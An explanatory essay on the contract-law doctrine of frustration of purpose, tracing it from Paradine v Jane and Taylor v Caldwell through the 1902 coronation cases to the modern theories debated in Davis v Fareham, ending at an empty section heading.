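# Frustration of Purpose: When a Contract or a Standing Instruction Outlives Its Reason

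## What frustration of purpose is, and the questions a claim must answer

Frustration of purpose is a doctrine of contract law that releases people from a contract when a later event has destroyed the reason for it, even though both sides could still do what they promised. Lawyers usually explain it with the example of a man who agrees to pay a high price for the use of a room on one particular day because its windows overlook the route of a king's procession. The king falls ill and the procession does not take place. The owner can still provide the room and the hirer can still pay for it, but he no longer has a use for it. On similar facts, the English Court of Appeal held in *Krell v. Henry* (1903) that the hirer did not have to pay the balance of the price.

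A party's disappointment alone does not frustrate a contract. Richenburg (2023) points out in *Happy and glorious (and, we hope, not frustrated)*, a note for Oxford's Bodleian libraries, that courts have refused to treat a change in the economic climate as frustration because that would let anyone escape a bad bargain.

### The rule that promises bind, and the first general exception

English law originally held that a promise binds whatever happens. The King's Bench set out this rule in *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a Civil War case in which a landlord sued his tenant for three years' rent. The tenant pleaded that Prince Rupert had invaded with an army, driven him off the land and kept him out, so that he could take no profits from it.

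The judges held that he still owed the rent. They distinguished duties that the law imposes from duties that a person takes on by contract. Under the general law, a tenant is responsible for damage to the house he occupies, unless a storm or an enemy destroys it. But a tenant who has promised to repair the house must repair it even after lightning has burnt it, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". Rent was a contractual duty. The judges also argued from fairness that a tenant who keeps the windfall of a good year must bear the loss of a bad one. They said he would owe the whole rent even if the sea covered the land.

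Lawyers often cite the case to show that impossibility is no excuse, but its facts are closer to those of the hired room. The tenant could still pay rent after the invasion, but he had lost the use of the land he was paying for. The court made him pay anyway.

Much of that position survives. In the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, the American Law Institute describes contract liability as strict, meaning that a person who breaks a promise owes damages even if he was not at fault. *The Role of Fault in Contract Law*, a book chapter, quotes this statement and rejects it, arguing that fault should be a building block of contract law because people hold moral views about right and wrong. Under present law, however, a party who wants release must show more than a lack of fault.

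The first general exception came two centuries after the Civil War case, in *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863). On 27 May 1861 two concert organisers, Taylor and Lewis, agreed to take the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days that summer, at £100 a day. On 11 June, six days before the first concert, an accidental fire destroyed the hall. The organisers sued the proprietors to recover the money they had spent on advertising and preparation.

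Mr Justice Blackburn, who gave the judgment of the court, accepted the old rule but confined it to contracts that are "positive and absolute". His exception has several parts:

- From the nature of the contract, the parties must have known at the outset that nobody could perform it unless some particular thing still existed when the time came, so that its continued existence was the foundation of what they were to do.
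- Neither of them must have guaranteed, expressly or by implication, that the thing would exist.
- The thing must then perish before any breach, without the fault of the party who was to perform.

Where all of this holds, the court reads into the contract a condition that excuses both sides.

The organisers and the proprietors had written no such condition. Blackburn justified it partly by what people who make such contracts would say if asked about the possibility, and partly by older decisions he thought rested on the same idea. If an author dies before finishing a book, his executors owe no damages. A man who has promised to return another's horse is released from the promise if the horse falls ill and dies without his neglect. Roman lawyers applied the same rule to a promise to deliver a particular slave who died before the delivery date. Blackburn held that the rule also applied to the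 music hall. The organisers did not have to take the gardens or pay for any of the four days, the proprietors did not have to provide a hall, and the organisers' claim for their wasted advertising failed.

Richenburg treats the decision as the beginning of the doctrine of frustration and describes contractual duties before the mid-nineteenth century as absolute. Blackburn's own examples suggest that this is slightly oversimplified, since the law already made exceptions for the death of an author or a horse, and he drew one principle out of them. The principle was still in use 160 years later. In *Court Rejects Contractor’s Claim That COVID-19 Rendered Performance Impossible* (2023), the law firm Bradley reported that a Massachusetts court had just used much the same formula in a dispute between a painting company and a construction company.

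### Frustration, impossibility, impracticability and mistake

The proprietors of the music hall could not provide it, while the owner of the room overlooking the procession still could provide the room, but the hirer no longer had a reason to want it. *Excused Performance*, a chapter from an American casebook, uses this difference to distinguish the two doctrines.

Impossibility releases a promisor when nobody could perform the contract, and the burnt hall is the standard example. The test is objective. In a paper on these defences, the law firm Hunton distinguishes performance that nobody can give from performance that this particular promisor cannot give, and only the first counts. A builder who runs out of money remains liable because someone else could finish the house.

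American courts have since relaxed the requirement, and the relaxed version is called impracticability. Suppose a haulier promises to carry a generator to a mountain town for $5,000, and a landslide then closes the only road. A heavy-lift helicopter could still deliver it, but for $200,000, far more than the parties had allowed for. In *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966), a federal appeals court required a party making such a claim to show that something unexpected had happened, that neither agreement nor custom had assigned the risk of it, and that it had made performance commercially impracticable. The court acknowledged that the doctrine marks a shifting line between the community's interest in enforcing contracts as written and the commercial senselessness of insisting on performance.

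In a typical frustration case, the person who wants release from the contract is the one who agreed to pay. Paying costs him exactly what he expected, so neither impossibility nor impracticability helps him. But the event has destroyed the value of what he was to get in return.

Mistake differs from all of these because the parties' assumption is already false when they make the contract. At 11 a.m. on 24 June 1902, a Mr Griffith agreed to hire a room in St James's Street to watch the coronation procession two days later, and paid £100 by cheque. Neither he nor the other side's agents knew that the decision to operate on the King, made at about 10 a.m., had already made the procession impossible. In *Griffith v. Brymer* (1903), Mr Justice Wright held that the contract was void because both sides had made it on a false supposition that went to the root of the matter. Griffith got his £100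 back. If he had made the agreement at 9 a.m., the decision to operate would have come after the contract, and the case would have been one of frustration.

That hour matters because a void contract never bound anyone, so the money goes back, whereas frustration ends a contract that was valid until the event, which leaves open whether the money must be returned. It is doubtful that so much should depend on timing. The introductory note to Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion*, a chapter of teaching materials, describes mistake as a false belief about the present and frustration as a false prediction about the future, and notes that courts have analysed nearly identical facts under either heading. The Restatement acknowledges the overlap with a section on frustration that already exists when the parties contract, and its commentary says that relief for mistake will often be appropriate in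 the same cases. English judges have also brought the tests together. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases*, a student guide, the Court of Appeal now asks whether a shared mistake has made performance "essentially different" from what the parties contemplated, a question that would work almost as well for a frustration claim.

### What discharge means

When a court accepts a claim of frustration, the contract is discharged, which means that the parties' remaining duties end and neither party is in breach. The owner of the room cannot sue for the unpaid price, and the hirer cannot sue because he saw no procession. The hirer also cannot insist on keeping the room at a reduced price, because discharge does not rewrite the bargain. Discharge takes effect only from the event onward, so the contract remains valid for what the parties did before it.

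### The questions in order

A court that faces a claim of frustration can take the issues in this order:

1. What was the purpose of the contract for the party who wants release?
2. Did the other side share that purpose, so that both of them built the bargain on it?
3. Did a later event, without the claimant's fault, destroy enough of the purpose?
4. Which party carried the risk of that event?
5. What happens to money that either side has already paid or spent?

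English and American courts word these questions differently. English judges have asked whether an event removed the "foundation of the contract", and in modern cases whether it would make performance "radically different" from what the parties promised. English lawyers also use "frustration" for both the burnt hall and the cancelled procession, while Americans keep "frustration of purpose" for cases like the procession. Under section 265 of the Restatement, American courts look for a party's "principal purpose" and for a "basic assumption" on which the parties contracted.

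The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts had to answer most of these questions in *Chase Precast Corp. v. John J. Paonessa Co.* (1991), where it first clearly defined the doctrine for the state. In 1982 the state's public works department hired Paonessa, a contractor, to improve two stretches of Route 128. The work included replacing a grass median strip with concrete, and Paonessa ordered 25,800 linear feet of concrete barriers from Chase, a manufacturer. Residents objected, and about a hundred of them sued on 6 June 1983. Paonessa told Chase the next day to stop production, and by the end of the month the department had settled with the residents and removed the permanent barriers from the project. Chase had made about half the order by then. Paonessa paid the contract price for that half, and Chase sued for the profit it would have made on the rest.

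The trial judge ruled for Paonessa on the ground of impossibility. The appeal courts upheld the result but said the correct ground was frustration of purpose. Paonessa could still have bought the remaining barriers, but it had no road on which the department would let it install them.

The court easily identified the purpose. Paonessa wanted the barriers for the highway projects, and Chase knew it. The requirement that both sides share the purpose matters more when a buyer's plans are private, because without it sellers would bear the risk of plans they had never heard of. The loss of purpose was just as clear here, because the project no longer needed the remaining barriers and Paonessa was not responsible for the department's change of mind. Other claimants fail at this stage. Richenburg notes that a contract with several purposes survives the loss of one if the others remain.

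Nearly all the argument in the Massachusetts case was about who bore the risk of cancellation. Paonessa's contracts with the department contained a standard clause that let the department drop items from the work. Its purchase orders to Chase had no similar clause. Chase could fairly argue that a contractor accepts the risk if it knows its customer may cancel but doesn't provide for that in its contract with its supplier. The same court had reasoned this way in 1911, in *John Soley & Sons v. Jones*. In 1991 it declined to follow that decision where it conflicted with the new ruling. It asked whether the parties could reasonably be thought to have foreseen the event as a real possibility and tacitly left the risk with the buyer. Although Chase had supplied the department before and knew how its contracts worked, the trial judge could reasonably have concluded that neither company contemplated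 the cancellation of so much of such a widely used item.

That last step is a weaker guide to other cases than it looks. The court treated the allocation of risk as a question of fact and upheld a finding that the trial judge had never expressly made. Another judge, on the same evidence, might have found that Paonessa took the risk. The note in *Reality and Illusion* offers a different test for when a contract is silent. Borrowed from accident law, it puts the loss on whichever party could best have prevented the event, insured against it or warned the other. Paonessa's case is weaker under that test, because it held the contract with the cancellation clause and could have copied the clause into its purchase orders.

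The financial side of this case was simple because Paonessa had paid for every barrier that Chase had made, so Chase stood to lose only its expected profit. In *Taylor*, the organisers had spent money on concerts that never took place, and release from the contract did not recover it. The coronation of 1902 raised a harder problem. Anderson, a law professor at DePaul University, compared two Court of Appeal decisions, made within months of each other, on rooms hired to watch the event. The court excused one hirer from paying but not the other. Parliament dealt with part of the problem some forty years later, in the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943.

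## The coronation cases: which contracts ended and which survived

Edward VII was to be crowned at Westminster Abbey on Thursday 26 June 1902. A state procession through central London was to follow, then a second procession on 27 June and a royal review of the navy on 28 June at Spithead, an anchorage off Portsmouth. Householders along the route let their front rooms to spectators, and boat owners hired out vessels for the review. Their customers agreed to prices they would not have paid on an ordinary day in June, and many promised to pay in advance.

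The King returned to London on 23 June, pale and leaning on a cane. The next morning his doctors decided to operate on an abdominal abscess, and at noon an official telegram announced the postponement throughout the Empire. The coronation took place on 9 August and the naval review a week later. Richenburg notes that many souvenir makers kept the June date on their mugs. People who had hired a window for 26 June had more money at stake. Some refused to pay, and others wanted their money back. Lawyers call the decisions that followed the coronation cases.

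The King's illness disrupted all of these contracts, so the differences in outcome must come from the contracts or from the judges who interpreted them.

### The flat in Pall Mall

Neither side disputed the facts of *Krell v. Henry* before the Court of Appeal (1903). Paul Krell went abroad in March 1902 and left his solicitor to let his rooms on the third floor of 56A Pall Mall. On 17 June C. S. Henry noticed an announcement in the windows offering the rooms for the coronation processions. The housekeeper told him he would have a good view, and he agreed to take the rooms on 26 and 27 June for £75.

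Three days later he wrote to the solicitor, declining to sign the formal agreement the solicitor had sent him. He enclosed a £25 deposit, promised the other £50 on 24 June, and asked the solicitor to confirm that he could use the rooms during the day, though not at night. The solicitor confirmed this by letter the same day. Those two letters formed the written contract, and neither man mentioned the coronation in them.

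Henry never paid the £50. Krell sued for it, and Henry counterclaimed for the return of his deposit. Mr Justice Darling decided both claims in Henry's favour on 11 August 1902, two days after the King's coronation. Krell appealed, and during the argument Henry's counsel gave up the claim to the deposit, so the appeal concerned only the unpaid balance.

Krell's counsel admitted that both men had expected a procession and that the price reflected it, but argued that this did not excuse Henry from paying. They said a court could excuse a customer when the thing he had contracted for perished or never came into being, as with the burnt music hall in *Taylor v. Caldwell*, but the flat was still there and Henry could have used it on both days. They argued that Krell had sold the right to look out of a window, with a chance of seeing a procession, and that the risk passed to Henry with that right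 because Krell could no longer let the rooms to anyone else. They also relied on *Turner v. Goldsmith* (1891), in which a man who had engaged an agent for a fixed term, and then gave up the business, still owed damages.

Their most interesting point was that if Henry won, every supplier in Krell's position would become an unpaid insurer against his customer's disappointment. That is a fair worry, but if Henry had to pay whatever happened, he would likewise be insuring Krell's coronation price for a room on an ordinary Thursday and Friday. One of them had to bear the risk, and neither had charged the other for it.

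Henry's counsel argued that nobody would pay £75 for two days' daytime use of Krell's third-floor flat, a rate of about £13,700 a year, except to watch the processions. They added that the royal proclamation had given the premises a special character, and that both sides had bargained on the assumption that the premises would keep it. On 20 June the rooms were a place to watch a procession on two particular days, but they had lost that character by the time the days came.

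Lord Justice Vaughan Williams, who gave the main judgment, accepted this. *Taylor* covered the destruction of a thing, and *Nickoll v. Ashton* (1901) had extended the rule to the failure of a state of affairs that the contract expressly mentioned and depended on. Krell wanted the court to extend the rule no further. Vaughan Williams held that the parties did not need to have written their assumption down, provided that circumstances both recognised showed that they had based the contract on it.

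So a court had to hear evidence of what the parties knew. Vaughan Williams drew support from *Jackson v. Union Marine Insurance*, an 1870s case about a ship due to carry iron rails to San Francisco. A jury in that case had decided whether the ship's delay had defeated the object of the voyage, although nothing in the written terms showed that time was important. He held that Henry could likewise bring evidence that the subject of his contract was rooms for viewing the coronation procession.

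Once he had admitted that evidence, Vaughan Williams described the contract as a licence to use the rooms "for a particular purpose and none other", not as a lease or an agreement for one. Most of the result follows from this description, because Krell could still provide a flat but could no longer provide a place for watching the processions.

Vaughan Williams told judges in later cases to ask three questions:

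1. What, in all the circumstances, was the foundation of the contract?
2. Did something prevent the performance of the contract?
3. Was it an event that the parties cannot reasonably be said to have had in contemplation when they contracted?

The judge found that the procession was the foundation of the contract, that its cancellation prevented performance, and that neither man could reasonably be supposed to have contemplated the cancellation. Both were therefore free of any further duty. Krell could still have opened the door and Henry could still have paid, so the second finding makes sense only if performance meant providing a view of the procession. That finding therefore depends almost entirely on the first, and nearly the whole decision rests on how the judge described the bargain.

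### The cab to Epsom

During the argument, someone raised an awkward comparison. Suppose a man agrees to pay £10 for a cab to Epsom on the day of the Derby, a famous horse race, and the fare is higher because of the race. Then the race cannot be held. If Henry does not have to pay for his rooms, it seems that this man should not have to pay for his cab.

Vaughan Williams thought that the cab contract would survive if the race was cancelled, partly because any other cab would have done as well. He also thought the man could still have insisted on being driven to Epsom, because his reason for going did not concern the cabman. A cabman who refused would have broken his contract. By contrast, Henry could not have insisted on having the rooms if the King had died before the coronation.

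The reason about special quality is weak if the comparison is with other suppliers, because Krell's neighbours presumably had excellent views too, and Henry might have been just as happy next door. It is stronger if the comparison is with other days. People will pay for a cab to Epsom on any day of the year, but few people would want a third-floor flat in Pall Mall for two days without the nights unless a procession was going to pass beneath it.

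The argument that the passenger could still insist on the ride is more useful, because it suggests a test for other cases. If the customer could hold a supplier who wanted to escape to the contract even after the event had failed, the parties had not made the event the foundation of the contract. But Vaughan Williams asserted without proving that Henry would have lost his right to the rooms. A man who had invited friends to lunch might well have wanted the rooms anyway. And if a court decides whether Henry could have kept the rooms by asking whether the procession was the foundation of the contract, the test is circular.

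The notes in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Krell v. Henry* (1903), an edited text with questions for students, explain the contrast by saying that the cabman simply agreed to drive to Epsom, not to drive there so that his passenger could watch the Derby. This accurately describes the judge's conclusion, but it does not explain how to choose between two descriptions of the same contract. Krell's counsel could likewise have said that Krell simply agreed to let Henry use some rooms, not to let him use them so that he could watch a procession.

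The cab's fare was also unusually high because of the event, but Vaughan Williams would have made the passenger pay it. A raised price may be evidence of what both sides had in mind, but on his reasoning it cannot end a contract by itself.

### Lord Justice Romer's doubt

The other two judges on the Court of Appeal agreed with the result. Lord Justice Stirling said the case was one of very great difficulty. Lord Justice Romer wondered whether Krell and Henry had considered the chance that the processions might not take place on the days fixed, or might not be visible from the flat, and whether Henry had taken on that risk. He agreed with the result because he regarded what the parties had contemplated as a question of fact, on which he did not think it right to differ from his colleagues.

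His doubt seems well founded. Anyone who agrees to pay £75 for a public event involving a sixty-year-old king can imagine that it might not happen. Others who dealt in coronation seats plainly did, since the contract in *Victoria Seats Agency v. Paget* (1902) had a clause about cancellation. Vaughan Williams answered that when both sides expect an event and base their contract on it, it is hard to say that either should have guarded against its failure. This explains why neither man was to blame for the gap in the letters, but not why Krell, rather than Henry, should lose £50 because of it.

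### The steamship at Spithead

The same three judges reached the opposite result in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903). Mr Hutton hired a steamship, the *Cynthia*, for 28 and 29 June so that he could take paying guests to the naval review. He paid £50 of the £250 price when he made the contract. The authorities then cancelled the review, although the fleet stayed at Spithead, and Mr Hutton refused to pay the remaining £200.

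Hutton seemed to have a better case than Henry. His contract stated that the hire was for viewing the naval review and for a day's cruise round the fleet, whereas Henry and Krell's solicitor had not mentioned the coronation in writing. The trial judge found in Hutton's favour, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and held him liable for the balance.

Vaughan Williams accepted that Hutton wanted to take people to see the review and to take them round the fleet, but these were Hutton's own purposes. Even if they had become impossible, as Hutton claimed, it did not follow that both parties had made the review the foundation of their contract.

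Romer took much the same view. The company had agreed to provide a ship for a particular voyage, and what the passengers hoped to see on the way concerned only the hirer. He found this case easier than that of the flat because he could put the risk on the hirer without the doubts he had expressed there.

Stirling thought the parties mentioned the review to define the voyage more exactly, not to make the contract depend on it. He reached this conclusion more readily because they had also agreed on a cruise round the fleet. The fleet was there, and Hutton might have found passengers willing to go round it. The review's cancellation had narrowed the object of the voyage, but Stirling treated that as Hutton's risk because carrying the passengers was Hutton's venture.

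### What separated the ship from the flat

The most obvious difference is that the fleet remained at Spithead. Hutton could still have used the *Cynthia* for one of his two purposes, while Henry had no procession to watch on either day. This fits the rule that a contract survives the loss of one purpose if others remain. The difference would be enough to explain the two results, but not all the judges relied on it.

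Stirling treated the remaining cruise as an extra reason for a conclusion he was already inclined to reach. Even if both of Hutton's purposes had failed, Vaughan Williams would not have released him. If the navy had sailed away on 27 June, at least two of the three judges would probably still have made Hutton pay, because they thought sightseeing was his concern and not the company's. The judges also hardly explored how much value the trip lost without the royal review. A day trip round anchored warships is worth something to the public, but presumably a good deal less than a review, and the report of Stirling's reasoning contains no estimate of how much of Hutton's income would have disappeared.

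Another explanation is that Hutton was in business. He meant to sell places on the ship and keep the profit, so it seems fair that he should also bear the loss if few people came. A commercial hirer can set his ticket prices to allow for a poor turnout, and the company had no share in what he earned. As far as the agreed facts show, Henry wanted the rooms only to watch the processions.

The hirer's profit motive cannot be the whole explanation, because people also hired rooms on the route as a business. In *Chandler v. Webster* (1904), the hirer planned to put up a stand in a Pall Mall room and sell seats. The Court of Appeal still treated the cancellation as ending the contract, although he lost on the separate issue of money already due. If seeking a profit were enough to place the risk on the hirer, the judges would not have needed that second issue.

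Romer explained the difference by saying that the purpose belonged to Hutton alone, whereas Krell and Henry shared theirs. But Krell had gone abroad and wanted £75, not a view of the procession. He shared Henry's purpose only in the sense that he knew of it, advertised for it and let the rooms on that basis. The steamship company also knew why Hutton wanted its ship, because the reason was in the contract, yet Hutton lost. Knowing the other party's purpose is therefore not enough to end a contract.

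Krell's notice in the window is a better basis for the distinction. He advertised the rooms for watching the processions, and his housekeeper recommended them for the view, so the event was part of what he was selling. Hutton's claim would have been closer to Henry's if the company had advertised places at the review instead of supplying a ship to a man planning his own excursion.

The cases seem best distinguished by the ordinary use of the thing hired. A steamboat company hires out ships for voyages, and it can sell a trip from Herne Bay to Spithead and back whether or not the king is there. A private flat is not normally let for daytime use over two days, and this one came onto the market only because of the processions. The same distinction explains the Epsom cab better than Vaughan Williams's remark that any other cab would have done.

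The test is whether the supplier could still offer something that people buy for its own sake, not whether the sale was part of the supplier's usual trade. A company that only let seats at processions would be doing its ordinary business when it sold a seat for 26 June, but without a procession, a seat on a wooden stand is worth even less than an afternoon in Krell's flat.

### Contracts that turned on an hour, a payment date or a clause

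Several other hirers had bargains much like Henry's, and their results depended on details unrelated to the purpose. The clearest example is *Griffith v. Brymer*, where the room was hired an hour after the decision to operate. Counsel cited two other coronation decisions, *Clark v. Lindsay* and *Blakeley v. Muller*, but the King's Bench judge treated the case as one of mistake. Griffith therefore recovered everything he had paid, while Henry, who had contracted four days earlier, gave up trying to recover his £25.

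The date on which money fell due could matter just as much. In *Blakeley v. Muller* (1903) the court treated the cancellation as the end of the contract but did not make the owner return money he had already received. Krell's counsel argued that this decision was wrong on the main point, but also relied on it to resist Henry's claim for the deposit. Henry's counsel abandoned that claim as soon as Krell's counsel raised the decision.

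Henry was also lucky with his own payment date. Vaughan Williams accepted an older rule, from *Stubbs v. Holywell Railway* (1867), that a later impossibility does not take away rights a party has already acquired. The £50 was due on 24 June, and Henry had all of that day to pay, so Krell could not have sued for the money until the day was over. Vaughan Williams said that the public announcement came early that morning. The official telegram went out at noon, which was also soon enough. If the letters had fixed 23 June instead, the £50 would already have been a debt when the doctors decided, and under the rule Henry would probably have had to pay it.

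In *Victoria Seats Agency v. Paget* the parties had provided for cancellation in the contract, so the court could rely on their words and did not have to ask what they had assumed. Such a clause is the most dependable way to deal with the risk. Krell and Henry could have included one by adding a sentence to either of their letters saying who would lose the £50 if the processions were cancelled.

### Whether the two leading cases can be reconciled

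One reading is that the two decisions are consistent because the owners sold different things. Krell sold a view of two processions, which he could not provide. The steamship company sold the use of a ship for a voyage, and both the ship and the destination were still available. Supporters of this reading can point out that the same judges decided both cases, and that Vaughan Williams wrote a full judgment for Henry but also rejected Hutton's claim. His cab example shows that he had a limit in mind. Like the passenger to Epsom, Hutton had a private reason for wanting an ordinary service.

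The opposing view is that these descriptions are labels a judge can attach once he has decided who should win. Each hirer agreed to pay for an event, each owner knew it, and no one in either case caused the cancellation. Both owners could still physically provide what they had promised. A judge could describe Krell as letting rooms that Henry wanted for a private reason, and the company as supplying a trip to a naval review, which is what the contract said. On this view Romer's doubt was right, and he could consistently have decided both cases for the owners.

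Fairness between the parties does not obviously separate the cases either. The coronation procession in August went along Pall Mall, and crowds went out in pleasure steamers to see the August review. Owners of windows and boats could therefore sell the same attraction again, while the hirers who had paid for June got nothing for their money. This second chance to sell makes Henry's release look less harsh on Krell, but it would have made Hutton's release less harsh on the company too.

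The better view is that the decisions can be reconciled, but only on a narrow ground. Krell himself had offered the rooms for watching the processions, and without the processions he had nothing left to offer that anyone would ordinarily buy. The company still had a usable ship and a fleet to visit, and Hutton had planned the excursion. These differences do not depend on how a judge describes the contract. They also make Henry's case unusual. Most goods and services keep some ordinary use after the customer's reason for buying them has gone, so most disappointed customers will be more like Hutton, or the man in the cab, than like Henry.

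| Case | Facts | Result | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Krell v. Henry* (1903) | Flat in Pall Mall for two days at £75, with £25 paid and £50 due on 24 June; no written mention of the processions | Contract ended; the hirer did not owe the £50 | Both sides treated the processions as the foundation of the contract |
| *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903) | Steamship for two days at £250, with £50 paid; the contract mentioned the review and a cruise round the fleet | Contract survived; the hirer owed the balance | The review was the hirer's own concern and risk, and the fleet was still there |
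| *Griffith v. Brymer* (1903) | Room in St James's Street for £100, agreed about an hour after the decision to operate | Contract void from the start; the hirer recovered the £100 | Shared mistake about facts that already existed |
| *Blakeley v. Muller* (1903) | A coronation contract with money paid before the cancellation | Contract ended; the owner kept the money | The payment came before the event |
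| *Victoria Seats Agency v. Paget* (1902) | Coronation seats, under a contract that provided for cancellation | The parties' own clause governed | Express term |

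## Why courts end such contracts: implied condition, construction or a just solution

Vaughan Williams released Henry because Krell and Henry had both based their contract on the processions, although their letters did not mention them. Judges have given three main justifications for ending a contract when its unstated basis disappears. Some have said that the parties tacitly agreed that the contract would end in that event. Others have said that the promises, properly read, do not extend to the new situation. Still others have said that the court itself ends the contract because enforcing it would be unjust. The choice of justification affects what evidence a court will hear and how far it may depart from the written terms, but it changes the result less often than the long debate might suggest.

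Lord Hailsham listed five theories in *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to release a tenant from a warehouse lease. Besides implied condition, construction and a just solution, he listed total failure of consideration, meaning that the claimant had received nothing of what he bargained for, and the removal of the contract's foundation. Neither of these two explains much. Total failure of consideration doesn't account for every case because, as Hailsham pointed out, frustration can end a contract that one side has already partly performed. He also thought it difficult to say what the foundation of a given contract is, and the coronation cases support him. The Supreme Court of New Zealand considered much the same theories in *Planet Kids Limited v Auckland Council* (2013). According to *Frustration of Contract*, an Australian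 case note, the variety of theories has always pleased academic lawyers and confused practising ones.

### An unspoken agreement that the contract would end

Lord Loreburn gave the best-known statement of the implied condition in *Tamplin Steamship v Anglo-Mexican Petroleum* (1916). The government had requisitioned a tanker during a five-year charter, and a majority of the House of Lords held that the charter continued. Loreburn said that a court should examine the contract and its circumstances to see whether the parties must have bargained on the basis that some thing or state of things would continue. If so, the court implies a term to that effect. He suggested asking whether the parties, had they thought of the changed conditions in advance, would have taken their chance or would have said, as sensible men, "if that happens, of course, it is all over between us".

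Under the implied condition theory, a judge can release a party without claiming any power to override the contract, because the judge is only enforcing a term the contract already contained. Loreburn insisted that no court has an "absolving power".

One objection to the implied-condition theory is that parties can't have agreed on what should happen after an event they didn't foresee. Lord Radcliffe called this a logical difficulty in *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), a House of Lords case. Lord Reid, in the same case, repeated an example from the Scottish judge Lord Sands. If a tiger escapes from a travelling menagerie and the milkgirl fails to deliver the milk, the milkman may well have an excuse, but it would be odd to say that his contract contains the unwritten words "tiger days excepted".

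Even parties who had thought of the event might not have agreed to end the contract. Lord Wright argued in 1944 that one side or the other would almost certainly have asked for reservations or compensation. Reid gave the example of *Horlock v. Beal* (1916), in which a seaman's ship was caught in Germany when war broke out. Reid could not believe that a reasonable seaman would readily have agreed to let the wages payable to his wife stop then.

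Defenders of the theory can reply that the parties need not have actually thought of the implied term, since people take many things for granted when they make a contract. In *Dahl v. Nelson* (1881), Lord Watson therefore looked for what the parties would presumably have agreed "as fair and reasonable men". This answers the objection about foresight, but the inquiry is no longer about the actual parties. Radcliffe remarked that they had by now become "disembodied spirits", replaced by a fair and reasonable man for whom only the court could speak.

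Lord Hoffmann offered a more modern defence of the implied condition. *"Frustration" in the Court of Appeal* (McLauchlan, 2013) explains that he regarded implying a term as part of working out what a contract would mean to a reasonable person who knew its background. On that view Loreburn was right after all, but his theory is hard to tell apart from construction.

### A promise that does not reach the new situation

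In *Davis*, a building firm contracted with Fareham council, in southern England, in July 1946 to build 78 houses in eight months for about £92,400. The price could rise or fall with certain wages and materials, and the firm owed £5 a week for each house it finished late. Skilled labour was scarce, and the winter brought an exceptionally long frost. The houses took 22 months and cost the firm £115,233, of which the council paid £94,424.

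The firm claimed that frustration had ended the contract and that the council therefore owed a reasonable price for the work, not the agreed one. An arbitrator agreed and awarded the firm about £17,000 more. The firm had sent a letter with its tender making the offer subject to adequate supplies of labour and materials, but the judges held that the letter was not part of the final contract.

All five judges in the House of Lords rejected the claim. Viscount Simonds said that disappointed expectations do not necessarily lead to frustrated contracts. He considered two theories and declined to choose between them because the firm lost under both. The parties would not have agreed to a term ending the contract, and if the doctrine rested on injustice instead, judges had to keep it within very narrow limits. The firm's counsel also could not say on what date the contract had ended, an answer Lord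 Morton thought honest and fatal to the claim.

Reid preferred construction, in which a court reads the terms in the light of the nature of the contract and the circumstances in which it was made, then asks whether the contract is "wide enough to apply to the new situation". If it is not, the contract is at an end. The judge does not have to imagine what the parties would have said about an event such as a labour shortage.

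English courts still use Radcliffe's wording of the test. Frustration occurs when, without either party's default, a contractual obligation can no longer be performed because the new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different" from what the party undertook. He summed up the claimant's position as "It was not this that I promised to do". Hardship, inconvenience and financial loss are not enough by themselves, because the significance of the obligation must also change.

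The firm had promised to build 78 houses and had built them, slowly and at a loss. Radcliffe added that the shortage was known to be possible in 1946, so the firm could have asked for a clause about it. Delay also carried different risks for the two sides, because the council had protected itself with a timetable and penalties, while the firm had to allow for delay when it chose its price.

Reid thought the choice of theory had two practical effects. If frustration depends on construction, it is a question of law, and judges can overrule an arbitrator who gets it wrong, as they did here. If it depends on whether the basis of the contract has gone, comparing what was expected with what happened looks more like a task for someone who knows the trade. The theories may also let in different evidence, because construction is subject to the ordinary limits on using material outside the contract.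 The House of Lords later reduced the first difference in *The Nema* (1982), where Lord Roskill said that whether a delay is long enough to frustrate a contract is often a question of degree for the arbitrator or trial judge to decide.

One objection to construction is that if a contract does not mention an event, even a close reading will not reveal an answer. Patrick Atiyah, a contract scholar, argued that the solution under Radcliffe's test does not depend on the parties' intentions, because the court simply applies a rule of law. Guenter Treitel, who wrote the leading English book on frustration, replied that the court takes some account of intention, because it identifies the circumstances in which the parties meant the contract to operate. The Supreme Court of New Zealand sided with Treitel.

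His reply is convincing for a contract like the one in *Davis*, where the penalties and price adjustments show how the parties divided the risks. It is less convincing for the two short letters between Henry and Krell's solicitor, because a judge has to supply more when the parties have written less.

### A fair result imposed by the court

In *Hirji Mulji v Cheong Yue Steamship* (1926), a shipping case in the Privy Council, Lord Sumner treated frustration as an exception, required by justice, to the old rule that contractual promises are absolute. He said its legal effect does not depend on the parties' intentions, opinions or knowledge of the event. The event must defeat their common object, not merely an advantage that one of them hoped to gain. Because both parties lose that object, the law relieves them both, and the contract ends immediately and automatically.

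This account describes openly what the court does, so nobody has to pretend that the milkman and his customer had a private understanding about tigers. But it raises the question of why a judge who may end a contract for the sake of justice may not improve it for the same reason.

In *British Movietonews v London and District Cinemas*, a dispute over the supply of newsreels, Lord Justice Denning claimed in the Court of Appeal that judges could qualify the literal terms of a contract when events the parties had not contemplated made that just. The House of Lords rejected this in 1951. Viscount Simon said that a contract stops binding people in a fundamentally different situation because, on its true construction, it does not apply there, not because the court thinks that outcome just and reasonable. Denning was later one of the Court of Appeal judges who rejected the building firm's claim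 in *Davis*, and Simonds agreed with him that the newsreel decision precisely covered it.

The main objection to Denning's claim concerns certainty. Radcliffe had much sympathy with the building firm, but warned that if an unfair price were enough to end a contract, an "untold range" of contracts would become uncertain and perhaps unenforceable. People make fixed-price contracts so that one party bears the risk of rising costs. If a judge can move that risk afterwards, the other party has paid for protection it may not get.

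This criticism does not refute Sumner's more modest position, because a judge can accept that the doctrine exists to prevent injustice without treating every injustice as a reason to apply it. Lord Justice Bingham took this approach in *The Super Servant Two* (1990), saying that the doctrine's object was to give effect to the demands of justice, but that courts must keep it within very narrow limits because frustration ends the contract.

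### The many factors of The Sea Angel

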